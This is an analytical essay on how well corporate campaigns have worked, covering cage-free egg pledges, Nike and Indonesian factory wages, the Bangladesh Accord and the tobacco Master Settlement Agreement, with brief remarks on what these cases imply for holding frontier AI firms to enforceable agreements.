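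Šimčikas predicted in 2019 that follow-through would be higher for eggs than for chicken, but didn't foresee how large the gap would be. His forecast was about birds over the long run, so it isn't directly comparable with a count of pledges on one date. Still, the 64% for eggs is well within his range of 48% to 84%, while the 6% for chicken is near the bottom of a range that started at 1%.

This is partly because campaigners demanded five changes at once. Many British companies have given their chickens more space and better living conditions but have resisted slower-growing breeds. These companies count as failures even though their chickens are probably better off, so the 6% figure understates how much has changed.

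The breeds are the most expensive part, partly because each farm produces less meat. Estimates of the total extra cost of production range from 6% to 22%, while American egg producers put the extra cost of cage-free housing at 8% to 19% or more. These percentages are similar, so the difference is probably in how much the ingredient matters to the company. A burger chain can absorb higher egg prices fairly easily, but a 15% increase in the cost of chicken threatens the whole business of a company that sells mostly chicken.

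Nobody publishes reliable figures on the supply of suitable chickens in the United States either, so it is hard for companies to plan their purchases and for campaigners to tell a real shortage from an excuse. The chicken commitment is also newer than the egg campaigns and has had less attention.

According to Faunalytics, the entire Dutch chicken industry now meets Beter Leven ("better life"), a stricter standard than the Better Chicken Commitment. Mendez and Peacock describe research by Saatkamp that attributes the change to pressure from campaign groups and a 2012 decision by several large retailers to stop selling conventional chicken. Because the retailers moved together, no chain had to charge more than its rivals, and farmers could be confident that someone would buy the higher-welfare chickens. The Dutch case is probably the best evidence that a few dominant buyers can bring about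 an expensive change without a law, but American chicken buyers have not done the same.

### Cage laws at the end of 2026

State laws against caging hens now matter more to the unfinished egg pledges, because the laws bind even the supermarkets that have backed away. Ten states have such laws by most counts and 11 by others, perhaps because those include Ohio, which bans cages only on new farms. Bollard and Buckland suspect that companies such as Walmart and Kroger may have progressed mainly because of laws in the seven states where they can't sell caged eggs.

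Governors and a judge have set back some of the state laws. In 2025 Nevada's governor suspended that state's ban for 120 days. In November 2026 a judge struck down Arizona's rule, which the governor there had already delayed (Fischer, 2026, *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule*). A Tucson restaurant owner had brought the case. *Eggs with a side of separation of powers* (Arizona Talks, 2026), an opinion article, sets out the objection that an agency had made the rule when only elected lawmakers could. The judge rejected the state agriculture department's claim to broad authority in the matter. Campaigners may win a ban more quickly when an agency can adopt it without a legislative vote, but in Arizona this also made the ban easier to remove.

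The federal government has sued states, arguing that their egg laws conflict with federal law. This is the main legal argument against the laws, and it is still undecided. In October 2026 a federal judge dismissed the case against Michigan because she found the government had no standing to sue, and did not decide whether the state's law conflicts with the federal Egg Products Inspection Act (Arney 2026, *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice lawsuit over Michigan’s cage-free egg law*). In California another federal judge let a similar case continue but allowed the state to appeal on standing (Law360, *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*).

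Congress has been a smaller threat so far. *Major victory for farmed animals* (Humane World Action Fund, 6 December 2026) welcomed news reports that negotiators had left the Save Our Bacon Act out of the farm bill. The group counts this as the fifth failed federal attempt since 2008 to override state animal-welfare laws. It says the act would have eliminated California's rules for hens as well as pigs. That may be overstated, since another advocacy page, *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*, describes a nearly identical clause as protecting sales of meat. Either way, the pork industry was the proposal's main backer, and The Humane League says egg producers now support the state bans.

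The European Commission has also broken a cage-free promise. After nearly 1.4 million people signed a petition against caged farming, it promised in 2021 to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it never did. The campaigners sued, and on 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not setting a new timetable, as Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026) reports. Campaigners could not have sued Walmart in the same way over a sentence on its website. But the ruling requires only a timetable, so the Commission could comply without banning anything.

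The Commission's livestock strategy, published in July, months before the ruling, had announced new rules for hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026. Leaked plans would give egg producers 12 years to change, so some hens could remain in cages until 2040, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026). That would be 19 years after the original promise, nearly three times as long as leading American restaurants and convenience stores took on average to fulfil theirs. Campaigners quoted in Humane World for Animals' *12 years is too long* (2026) called the proposal a major step forward but asked for a shorter transition. By mid-2025, 62% of Europe's hens were already cage-free, even though no EU-wide ban on enriched cages was in force.

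## What apparel campaigns changed in factories

Campaigners pressed Nike for six years over the factories that made its shoes before the company announced its best-known reforms in 1998. It was largely up to Nike to carry them out. In 2013, about three weeks after a building collapse in Bangladesh killed 1,134 workers, dozens of clothing brands signed a contract with trade unions on factory safety there. If a brand broke the contract, the unions could take it to arbitration. The two cases suggest that campaigners gain by asking for an enforceable agreement instead of a promise, although the deaths in Bangladesh make the comparison imperfect.

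### Six years to a speech

Nike designs shoes and pays independent factories to make them, so like the egg buyers it could demand changes that other companies would have to make. Jeff Ballinger, an American labour activist, studied Indonesian workers at these factories with grants from the US government's aid agency. *Harper's* published his short article on them in 1992, and CBS broadcast a report featuring him in 1993. By the end of 1994, *The New York Times*, *The Economist* and *Rolling Stone* had run critical articles (Harrison and Scorse, *Improving the Conditions of Workers?*, 2005). Boycotts of Nike, Reebok, Adidas and Gap spread to hundreds of college campuses.

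Nike adopted a code of conduct in 1992, but its founder, Phil Knight, did not make its most famous promises until May 1998. He promised that new workers in its shoe factories would be at least 18, that these factories would meet American standards for indoor air, and that outside groups would take part in inspections. He promised nothing on wages, although low pay had been a main complaint from the start. Yet the best evidence that the campaigns helped workers is about wages in the years before the speech.

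### Wages in Indonesia

Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse used the Indonesian government's compulsory survey of factories with more than 20 workers, which covered about 13,000 factories in 1990. Campaigners had concentrated on factories that made textiles, clothing and shoes for foreign brands. If the campaigns worked, wages at those factories should have risen faster than at exporting and foreign-owned factories in other industries. Their 2005 article gives average yearly pay for production workers in 1996 dollars.

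| Type of factory | 1990 | 1996 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting: textiles, clothing, shoes | $623 | $886 | $263 |
| Exporting: other industries | $824 | $905 | $81 |
| Foreign-owned: textiles, clothing, shoes | $756 | $967 | $211 |
| Foreign-owned: other industries | $1,517 | $1,618 | $101 |
| Domestic: textiles, clothing, shoes | $459 | $613 | $154 |
| Domestic: other industries | $483 | $661 | $178 |

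Exporters in the targeted industries raised pay by $182 more than other exporters did. The gap for foreign-owned factories was $110, which could be due to chance. Domestic factories, which had no well-known customer for campaigners to embarrass, raised pay slightly less in the targeted industries than elsewhere.

These raw comparisons also capture the effect of a much bigger change, a rise in the minimum wage. American groups had filed seven petitions asking their government to withdraw Indonesia's trade privileges over its labour record, and Indonesia responded by roughly doubling its real minimum wage. In a 2004 working paper, *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, Harrison and Scorse separated the two effects by measuring how far each factory's 1990 pay fell below the 1996 minimum. On average, the gap was 50% and factories closed about half of it, so the new minimum raised wages by about 25%. Harrison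 and Scorse attributed any extra wage growth in the targeted factories to the campaigns.

In the working paper, the extra growth over six years was about 12% for foreign-owned factories and 17% for exporters, after adjusting for differences such as workers' education. Year-by-year data gave 20% to 25% for exporters. The 2005 article compared factories in districts where Nike, Reebok and Adidas had suppliers with exporting and foreign-owned factories in the same industries elsewhere, and again found extra growth of 20% to 25%. This test is more convincing because a worldwide boom in shoe sales should have helped both groups. Skilled workers' pay did not rise faster in the targeted districts, which also counts against a boom as the explanation.

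Harrison and Scorse also found in the working paper that better compliance with the minimum wage explained all of the extra wage growth at exporters targeted by the campaigns. Many Indonesian factories paid less than the minimum, an offense that carried a fine of about $50, and by 1995 fewer than 40% of domestically owned factories paid it on average. Targeted exporters closed the whole gap between their old pay and the new minimum, while a typical factory closed half of it.

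So the campaigners were getting brands to enforce a minimum wage law that the government barely enforced. The Feminist Majority Foundation reported that Nike dropped four Indonesian contractors for breaking Nike's rules or paying less than the minimum wage, and said it would take one of them back if it complied. Losing Nike's orders was a much bigger threat than a $50 fine. But without a higher legal minimum, the same pressure might have raised wages very little.

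### Jobs and closures

In the working paper, Harrison and Scorse found no significant job losses from the campaigns beyond those from the higher minimum wage, which they estimated reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points across manufacturing. The average exporter in the targeted industries grew from 404 production workers to 766. Labour made up about 4% of the price of a $90 Nike shoe, so even doubling wages would have added only $3.60 to the cost.

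The final version of Harrison and Scorse's study, *Multinationals and Anti-sweatshop Activism* (2010), also reports large wage gains and no significant effect on employment. But they found lower investment, falling profits and a higher risk of closure for smaller plants. Factory owners therefore seem to have paid part of the cost of a concession campaigners had demanded from Nike.

The two versions differ on which factories closed. In the 2004 version, the extra closures were among exporters with more than 100 workers, whose yearly risk of closing was 2 to 5 percentage points higher, while small exporters showed no clear effect. The published article deserves more weight, but the reversal suggests the results on closures depend heavily on how the comparison was set up.

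In *The impact of anti-sweatshop activism on employment*, Makioka (2021) used the Indonesian data to challenge the finding on jobs as well. He argued that the targeted and untargeted firms had been too different to compare directly, so he built a comparison group from firms whose employment had followed a similar path before the campaigns. He found that the campaigns reduced employment at multinationals. *No Sweat?* (Mahmood and Powell, 2024) gives his estimate as 29.8%. Foreign-owned factories in these industries were generally growing, so they probably hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. By that estimate, a factory with 1,127 production workers in 1996, the average for the group, would have had about 1,600 without the campaigns.

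Part of the disagreement is about which job losses to attribute to the campaigns. Harrison and Scorse subtract the average effect of the minimum wage before they look for job losses from activism, whereas Makioka's estimate includes losses from greater compliance with the minimum wage. If the campaigns raised pay by making factories obey the law, it seems fair to count the jobs lost through compliance too. Mahmood and Powell report that the 2010 article put the employment loss from the minimum wage at 12% to 36%, depending on the method. The wage gains are fairly well established, but it's much less clear that they caused no job losses.

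Harrison and Scorse were cautious about applying their results elsewhere. Pay in the targeted factories had been among the lowest in Indonesia, and the shoes sold at high margins under brands that depended on their image. They expected campaigns to do less well in industries with thin margins and no famous brands. Nike was already moving production to China, Vietnam and Cambodia.

### What audits missed

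After the campaigns, most large brands relied on codes of conduct, which set rules for suppliers on matters such as wages, working hours, child labour and fire safety. The brand requires its suppliers to accept the code, then sends staff or hired auditors to check. These inspectors walk through the factory, look at payroll and time records, interview some workers, and give the factory a grade and a list of problems to fix. A factory that keeps failing may lose orders.

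Factories can coach workers before these visits or keep a second set of books. The brand's purchasing staff can also undermine the code by demanding low prices and fast delivery, which a factory may only manage by making people work overtime that the code forbids.

Richard Locke, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two colleagues obtained Nike's audit records for more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. Conditions improved at some factories, but at most they stayed the same or got worse. Monitoring did little by itself, but it worked much better when Nike also helped factories schedule their work and improve quality, which addressed some of the causes of excessive overtime. In a separate study, Locke and a colleague visited two Mexican clothing factories with similar audit scores and found much better pay and job satisfaction in one than in the other,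 so audit scores are a less complete measure of working conditions than they seem.

This is consistent with the wage gains in Indonesia. A minimum wage is a single number that anyone can check against a payslip, and reporters were watching a few districts closely. Nike's code was harder to check because it covered dozens of practices in many countries that reporters were unlikely to visit.

The problems persisted. In 2011 the Associated Press obtained an internal Nike report, quoted in ThinkProgress' *Meet the Indonesian Workers Who Make Your Nikes*, which found that nearly two-thirds of 168 factories making its Converse shoes failed the company's own standards. In early 2026, three decades after the campaigns, *The Oregonian* and ProPublica interviewed roughly 100 workers at Nike's Indonesian suppliers, who said they earned the minimum wage or slightly more. Nike says workers at its main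 suppliers earn on average nearly double the local minimum, but it told the reporters that this was a global figure.

Brands reward compliance to some extent. Distelhorst and Locke's *Does Compliance Pay?* found that importers preferred to buy from factories that met basic standards, mainly in clothing, which activists had targeted. But most of the exporters in the study still fell short of those standards. Amengual and Distelhorst found that a failing audit grade improved compliance among Gap's suppliers if it came with a threat to cut orders. Without that threat, a factory has little reason to change in response to an audit.

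### The Bangladesh Accord

Auditors had inspected at least two factories in the Rana Plaza building before it collapsed in April 2013, but the European industry code they used did not cover structural safety. Government inspection was also weak. Officials announced their visits in advance and could wait up to three years before returning to a factory that had broken the rules, according to *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020).

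The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which mostly European brands signed that May, differed from a code of conduct in several ways. It was a five-year contract with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their findings and each factory's progress on repairs. If a factory refused to make repairs, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from it. This was a much stronger sanction than one brand could impose, because the factory couldn't replace a strict customer with a more lenient one from the same group.

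The unions could also take brands to arbitration. In 2016 they brought cases against two companies they accused of failing to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both companies settled, one for $2.3 million. That is a small sum for a global brand, but campaigners never had a comparable way to make Nike keep the promises in Knight's speech.

Walmart, Gap, Target and other North American companies declined to sign and instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The Alliance also ran a five-year programme of inspections and repairs, but it had no union signatories and its binding commitments were weaker, including on paying for repairs. By the end of 2018, each group reported that factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards inspectors had found.

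Factories under the Accord, the enforceable agreement, repaired no larger a share of their hazards than those under the Alliance, the companies' own scheme. However, both groups reported their own results, and many factories supplied members of both, so each may have benefited from the other's inspections. The Alliance also had good reason to keep up with the Accord, which campaigners constantly held up as the better model. It is therefore hard to know how a voluntary scheme would have performed without the Accord.

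Factory owners paid for most of the work under both the Accord and the Alliance. Bossavie and colleagues say the two schemes gave some help with financing, but buyers were also pressing factories to lower their prices. Some factories raised workers' production targets to recover the money, and others closed.

### Safer factories, but at what cost?

Bossavie and colleagues used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey, from 2003 to 2016, to estimate how workers fared after the collapse. They compared garment workers with a combined group from other industries that had followed similar trends before 2013. Working conditions improved substantially, by 0.45 standard deviations. Women's wages rose 20% in 2013, when the government also increased the garment industry's minimum wage, but the gain had disappeared by 2015. By 2016 their wages were 20% to 25% below the level expected from the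 comparison group. Women were also working 3.4 more hours a week and were less likely to have a written contract, though Bossavie and colleagues consider the evidence on contracts only suggestive.

They think women may have lost more because improving conditions for them cost factories more. Their estimates cover everything that changed after the disaster, including the minimum wage and brands' reluctance to use small subcontractors, so the estimates don't isolate the Accord's effect.

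Estimates of job losses have the same problem. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* (Grier, Mahmood and Powell, 2023) estimates that the response to Rana Plaza left Bangladesh with 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3% fewer garment jobs by 2017. But industry data in Bossavie and colleagues' paper show no noticeable fall in total garment employment. Both can be right if the industry would otherwise have kept growing. A workforce that stayed the same size for four years would be about 28% smaller than one that grew by nearly 9% a year. The industry had grown faster than this since the early 1980s, but it was already very large by 2013 and may have been about to slow anyway.

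Powell and Mahmood are right that these jobs matter, though Powell is a long-standing critic of anti-sweatshop campaigns. They estimate that Bangladeshi factories which newspapers called sweatshops paid workers enough to live on an average of $5.81 a day, adjusted for local prices, in a country where more than half of people lived on less than $3.65. The comparison makes the pay look somewhat better than it was because it assumes that each worker supports only herself. Still, a woman who lost such a job could easily end up poorer.

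A more precise experiment found gains without these drawbacks, though it tested a much smaller change. Bangladesh had passed a law requiring factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers, and the Alliance's 29 brands had promised to enforce it. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau (2022) worked with the Alliance to choose half of 84 factories at random for six months of close monitoring, while the other half waited. Because the choice was random, other events should have affected both groups equally.

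Legal compliance in the monitored factories rose by 0.20 standard deviations, and their committees met more often. An index of physical safety and awareness rose by 0.14 standard deviations. In the 62 factories with medical records, the share of workers visiting the clinic fell by about 15%. Recorded injuries rose slightly, which Boudreau attributes to workers reporting more minor ones. She found no loss of wages or jobs. Several months later, compliance was still higher, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

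Most of the benefits went to well-managed factories. Poorly managed ones did not become safer, and their workers reported lower job satisfaction. This fits Locke's finding that inspections work better when the brand also helps the factory improve. The Alliance helped fund Boudreau's experiment but could not block its publication. Her results show that brands can enforce a modest law with little harm to workers, but not whether the same is true of expensive building repairs.

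### Why the Accord has lasted

The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, but the Accord still operates and has been called the International Accord since 2021. In September 2026 it announced that 300 brands had signed, its highest number so far (International Accord, 2026). They buy from more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan.

Keeping the Bangladesh agreement in force has taken repeated campaigning. When it was about to expire in 2021, activists pressed brands to remain legally liable and won a successor lasting only 26 months, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Campaigners and labour activists celebrate new Accord on health & safety* (2021). In November 2023 the signatories agreed to three more years with an automatic extension of another three, as Chua (2023) reported in *International Accord Renewed for Record-Breaking 6 Years*.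 The agreement should therefore run until late 2029. Automatic renewal helps campaigners because brands that want to leave can't wait for public attention to fade before the next negotiation.

Enforcement may have become less independent, though. The RMG Sustainability Council, a local body, has run the inspections in Bangladesh since 2020, and its board includes factory owners as well as brands and unions.

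The Accord's narrow scope has probably helped it too. Engineers can agree on whether a fire door opens or a column can bear its load, just as anyone can check whether a hen is in a cage. But safe buildings don't guarantee decent pay. In November 2026, after protests over the minimum wage, the Clean Clothes Campaign was again asking brands to support Bangladesh's garment workers (Lawler, 2026, *Fashion brands urged to back Bangladesh workers*). Campaigners still have to appeal to companies that have made no enforceable commitment on wages.

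The design would need changes to work for AI because a frontier AI firm is its own producer. Others, such as large customers, insurers or staff, would need the power to penalize the firm the way clothing brands penalize their suppliers.

### How much the disaster did

Campaigners had worked on the idea behind the Accord for years before it came together in three weeks, faster than even the cage-free wave. Unions and labour groups had drafted a binding safety agreement for Bangladesh that would take effect once four brands signed. PVH, the owner of Calvin Klein, signed in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo followed in September. That November, a fire at a Bangladeshi factory killed 112 workers. When Rana Plaza collapsed five months later, the agreement still had only two signatories.

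Brands clearly signed so quickly because of Rana Plaza. Campaigning alone had won two signatures in about a year, and even 112 deaths had not brought in the other two brands. But the campaigners' earlier work influenced what brands signed. Without a draft agreement and an organised coalition, brands might well have responded to Rana Plaza with more audits, or with the kind of scheme the Alliance became. AI campaigners could also draft an enforceable agreement before any disaster, though they can't count on a disaster to get it signed. Walmart and Gap faced the same headlines as the European brands after Rana Plaza and still refused to sign.

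## How tobacco's few dominant firms resisted and settled

Four companies sold about 97% of American cigarettes in 1998, when they agreed to pay 46 states billions of dollars a year indefinitely. Like frontier AI firms, they were producers rather than buyers. Many campaigners ultimately wanted customers to stop buying cigarettes. For more than 40 years the companies made voluntary promises and broke most of them, and they made large concessions only after the states sued.

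### Promises in place of rules

On 15 December 1953 the heads of nearly all the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the executives feared for the industry's survival, according to PBS's *A Council of War*. With the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. In January they ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in 448 newspapers that reached an estimated 43 million people.

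The companies said they believed their products were not harmful. They promised to support research into smoking and health and to cooperate closely with public health officials. George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, said in a speech that year that if the company had any thought that it was selling something harmful, "we would stop business tomorrow".

Some executives may have believed this, but their own scientists had reason to doubt it. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers and concluded that clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. His colleague Alan Rodgman wrote in 1962 that much of the company's data on smoke remained unpublished, partly because it concerned compounds that cause or promote cancer.

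The committee did pay for research, so by a count of grants the companies were keeping that promise. But its first scientific board included nobody known to think that cigarettes caused disease. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists it funded said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, called the approach a "holding strategy" that included "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". SourceWatch reproduces the memo from a later court ruling.

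The industry made its next big promise in 1964. That January, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking was a health hazard, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, proposed warnings on packs and in advertisements. Within a month of the FTC's hearings, the industry announced a voluntary advertising code, according to EBSCO. The code banned health claims and advertising aimed at people under 21. Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, would enforce it with fines of up to $100,000. As written, the code was much stronger than a cage-free pledge, which normally has no outside enforcer and no fines.

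The chairman of R.J. Reynolds, Bowman Gray, told senators that no government action on cigarette advertising or labelling was necessary, in testimony quoted by the Cry Wolf Project. In 1965 Congress required a warning on packs but temporarily stopped the FTC from requiring one in advertisements. The code only partly explains this outcome, because legislators from tobacco-growing states had a lot of power, but they could cite the code to support their position.

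Richards, Tye and Fischer, in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*, reviewed the code's first 32 years. They found that companies had regularly violated its main provisions and had quietly dismantled the enforcement system soon after adopting it. The industry kept citing the code as a reason to avoid regulation.

Internal documents from other countries suggest that this was deliberate. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a British tobacco company, which shows that companies knew voluntary agreements were ineffective. The companies promoted these agreements anyway, to prevent mandatory rules and gain access to governments. In Lebanon, industry representatives facing a proposed advertising ban in 2000 planned a list of "reasonable concessions" that would "put the matter to bed" for years, according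 to *The tobacco industry’s thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon*.

Even a legal restriction could benefit the companies. According to a Mother Jones timeline, Philip Morris president Joseph Cullman saw an advantage in giving up television advertising in 1969, because launching a brand without it would be too expensive for new competitors. In the resulting bargain with Congress, industry lawyers also obtained a clause that became a key defence against lawsuits.

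Television and radio accounted for 61% of cigarette marketing in 1970, according to the FTC's *Cigarette Report for 2022* (2023). After the broadcast ban took effect in 1971, the companies moved the money to newspapers, magazines and billboards, and by 1975 they were spending more in total than before. Cigarette sales rose every year until 1981.

### Joe Camel and the boycotts

In the 1990s INFACT, an American group that had led the boycott of Nestlé over infant formula, asked shoppers to boycott the food brands of the two largest cigarette companies. Philip Morris owned Kraft, and RJR Nabisco sold Oreos as well as Camels. Harris later suggested pressing AI companies through their other businesses in the same way. INFACT particularly objected to Joe Camel, a cartoon character who had advertised Camels since the late 1980s.

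R.J. Reynolds dropped Joe Camel in July 1997, and INFACT counted this as a victory. The boycott may have added to the pressure, but the company had more serious problems by that summer. In August 1996 the Food and Drug Administration had published a rule, described by FindLaw, to regulate cigarette sales to minors and limit most advertisements that children could see to plain black text. In May 1997 the Federal Trade Commission accused the company of using the character to promote smoking to children. In June the big cigarette companies accepted a proposed national settlement that would have banned cartoons anyway.

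The company was also about to face trial in California, where a lawyer named Janet Mangini had sued over the character in 1991. When R.J. Reynolds settled with her in September 1997, it acknowledged that her case had been an early and significant driver of the controversy that led it to drop the campaign. The two sides negotiated that wording, so it may be generous to Mangini, but it is still the company's own account. Her case probably did more than the boycott to end the campaign.

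Reputation mattered to Philip Morris. Its internal documents show that top executives seriously considered taking the company out of the tobacco business, partly because of campaigns against the industry. The company stayed in the business, worked on its image and renamed its parent company Altria. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants to persuade an AI firm to stop building frontier models.

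### What the states won

Smokers had been suing cigarette companies since the 1950s and had almost always lost, often because jurors thought smokers had accepted the risk. In May 1994 Mississippi sued on different grounds, arguing that the state had never chosen to smoke but had to pay for treating poor smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Dozens of other states filed similar suits.

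Liggett, which had only 2.4% of the market, broke from the industry's united defence in 1997 and helped federal and state investigators, according to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*. In an industry with few firms, one defector may have evidence against all the others, and a small firm has less to lose by cooperating.

The national settlement proposed in June 1997 would have cost the companies $368.5 billion over 25 years. It needed an act of Congress, and the companies withdrew their support as senators demanded more. After the bill failed, the states negotiated a narrower deal that didn't need Congress. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls this deal "much watered-down". Four states, including Mississippi, had already settled separately. In November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip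 Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard.

The companies agreed to make annual payments forever, worth an estimated $206 billion over the first 25 years. They gave up billboards, cartoons, branded merchandise and advertising aimed at young people, and accepted limits on sponsorship. They also had to publish internal documents from the lawsuits, the source of much of what researchers now know about the Frank Statement. The agreement closed the research body that had grown out of that statement, and the companies may not revive it, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Summary of the Master Settlement Agreement*. In return, the states gave up their past and future claims.

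The $206 billion greatly overstates what the deal cost the companies. Payments depend on how many cigarettes each company sells, so they work like a tax on future sales. On the day of the signing, the largest companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. Their main rivals faced the same charge, and most smokers were addicted, so the companies could pass the cost on to their customers. An AI firm could similarly pass on a safety charge that all its rivals paid, but it would find the cost of a pause harder to pass on.

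### Companies outside the deal

After the 45-cent price rise, any cigarette maker that hadn't signed the settlement could undercut the four big companies and take their customers. Smokers would then get cheap cigarettes, and the states would lose money because the payments they received depended on the signers' sales.

The agreement encouraged small companies to join. Those that signed within 90 days paid only on sales above roughly their existing market share. More than 50 companies have joined since 1998.

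States also passed laws requiring every company that stayed out of the settlement to deposit money in an interest-earning escrow account for each cigarette it sold. Before adjusting for inflation, the deposit was about 19 cents a pack in 1999 and about 38 cents from 2007. The company gets the money back after 25 years if nobody has sued, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Tobacco Non-Participating Manufacturer NPM Issues*. The deposits removed most of the price advantage of staying out and guaranteed that a company would have money to pay if a state later won a case against it.

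A state might still neglect to collect the deposits, so the agreement made neglect expensive. The signers may pay less if their combined market share falls more than two percentage points below its 1997 level and independent economists find that the settlement was a significant factor. For moderate losses of market share, the formula is:

percentage cut in payments = 3 × (percentage points of market share lost − 2)

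If the signers lose seven points of market share in a year when they owe $8 billion, their payment is cut by 15%, or $1.2 billion. A state that "diligently enforced" its deposit law is exempt from the cut, and its portion falls on the states that did not. If states entitled to half the payments were negligent, each would lose 30% of its payment. A state loses the most if it is the only negligent one. A small state due 2% of the total would then lose its entire $160 million, because the agreement caps a state's loss at that year's payment.

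North Dakota's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, asked a state legislative committee to pass the deposit law. She said the state would always receive at least 35% of its money with the law, but "you could go down to zero" without it. Every state in the settlement passed the law.

The deposit law worked badly at first, as three former federal judges explain in the Arbitration Panel's *Common Case Findings, State-Specific Findings for the State of Maryland* (2023). A company could sell in a state for up to 15 months before its first deposit was due, then leave and start again in another state. Some manufacturers were in countries where American officials could hardly serve legal papers, let alone collect a judgment. The law also let a company reclaim all of its deposit except the state's share of the national settlement. If a company sold only in a state with a 2% share and deposited $10 million,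 it could get about $9.8 million back.

By 2005 most states had removed the refund clause. They had also created lists of approved cigarettes and could act against any wholesaler or shop that sold an unlisted brand. This was a big improvement, because a state could easily reach a local shop even if it couldn't reach a foreign factory.

Federal data in the FTC report suggest the repairs helped. In 1998 the Department of Agriculture's estimate of cigarette consumption exceeded the major manufacturers' reported sales by about 6 billion cigarettes. The gap grew to 32 billion in 2003, about 8% of consumption, then shrank to about 21 billion in 2006. The gap includes sales by small companies that had joined the settlement, so it only roughly indicates the market share of companies that hadn't.

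Some companies joined the settlement and then didn't pay all they owed. General Tobacco, the largest company outside it until joining in 2004, failed to make its full back payment two years later. Forty-two states agreed to let it keep selling anyway, and took action only after it missed further payments.

The agreement never defined "diligently enforced", and the two sides have argued over the phrase ever since. New York recovered $550 million held in escrow during a decade-long dispute, according to CSP Daily News' *New York Tobacco Cos Settle MSA Disputes*. In November 2023 the arbitrators were still ruling on whether states had been diligent between 2005 and 2007.

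An agreement among frontier AI firms would have the same problem with developers who didn't sign, and a state couldn't stop their models at a warehouse as it could cigarettes. The agreement would probably need the cooperation of the companies through which developers reach users, such as cloud providers and app stores.

### Less smoking, more marketing

Major manufacturers' cigarette sales fell by 10.3% in 1999, the first full year of higher prices, after falling by 4.2% the year before. The Department of Agriculture, which also counted smaller companies, estimated a drop of only 6.5%, so some smokers probably switched to cheaper brands.

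The share of high-school students who smoked rose from 27.5% in 1991 to 36.4% in 1997, then fell to 21.9% in 2003 and 3.8% in 2021, according to the government's Youth Risk Behavior Survey. The timing fits the settlement, but *Dramatic Reductions in Cigarette Smoking Prevalence among High School Youth* notes that other policies arrived in the same period. States raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking indoors, and a large federal tax increase followed in 2009. A single price rise in 1998 can't explain a decline that continued for more than 20 years. Among adults, smoking fell from 23.3% in 2000 to 9.9% in 2024, according to the American Lung Association's *Key Findings*.

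The marketing limits had much less effect than they seemed likely to have. The companies obeyed the billboard ban, and their spending on outdoor advertising fell from $295 million in 1998 to $9 million in 2000. But outdoor and transit advertising together had been only 5% of their marketing spending. Total marketing spending rose by $1.5 billion in 1999, more than four times what they had spent on those two categories. The figures below come from the FTC and are not adjusted for inflation. The cost per pack is total spending divided by packs sold.

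| Year | Cigarettes sold (billions) | Marketing spending (billions) | Spending per pack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 458.6 | $6.73 | $0.29 |
| 1999 | 411.3 | $8.24 | $0.40 |
| 2003 | 360.5 | $15.15 | $0.84 |
| 2010 | 282.9 | $8.05 | $0.57 |
| 2022 | 173.5 | $8.01 | $0.92 |

The companies now spend most of this money on making cigarettes cheaper. In 2003 they spent $10.8 billion on price discounts, about 60 cents a pack, more than the price rise they had announced on the day of the settlement. In 2022 discounts made up 85.9% of their marketing spending. Levy (2022) warns that discounting can undermine tax increases, since a company can use it to keep prices low for the smokers most likely to quit. The settlement did not restrict discounts, so the companies could keep every promise about advertising and still weaken tax increases, one of the best-supported ways to reduce smoking.

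A federal court also found that the companies had not stopped misleading the public. The Justice Department sued them in 1999, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had conspired for decades to deceive people about smoking. The appeals court quoted her finding that their basic position on smoking and health "remains virtually unchanged" from the 1950s, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections. *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports that the first ones appeared on television and in major newspapers in November 2017, after years of appeals.

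### Four years or forty-five

The states reached the settlement four and a half years after Mississippi filed its lawsuit. That was fast against such a tough opponent, but it came almost 45 years after the Frank Statement.

The longer figure seems fairer. The states could not have brought the same case in 1964, because Medicaid didn't exist until 1965. They also relied on decades of medical research and on internal documents that became public only in the 1990s. In January 1954, 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and by 1999, 92% did. Local campaigns also helped change attitudes. Arizona restricted smoking in public places in 1973, and by 1978 an industry study had concluded that the nonsmokers' rights movement was the industry's greatest threat, according to Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Tobacco*.

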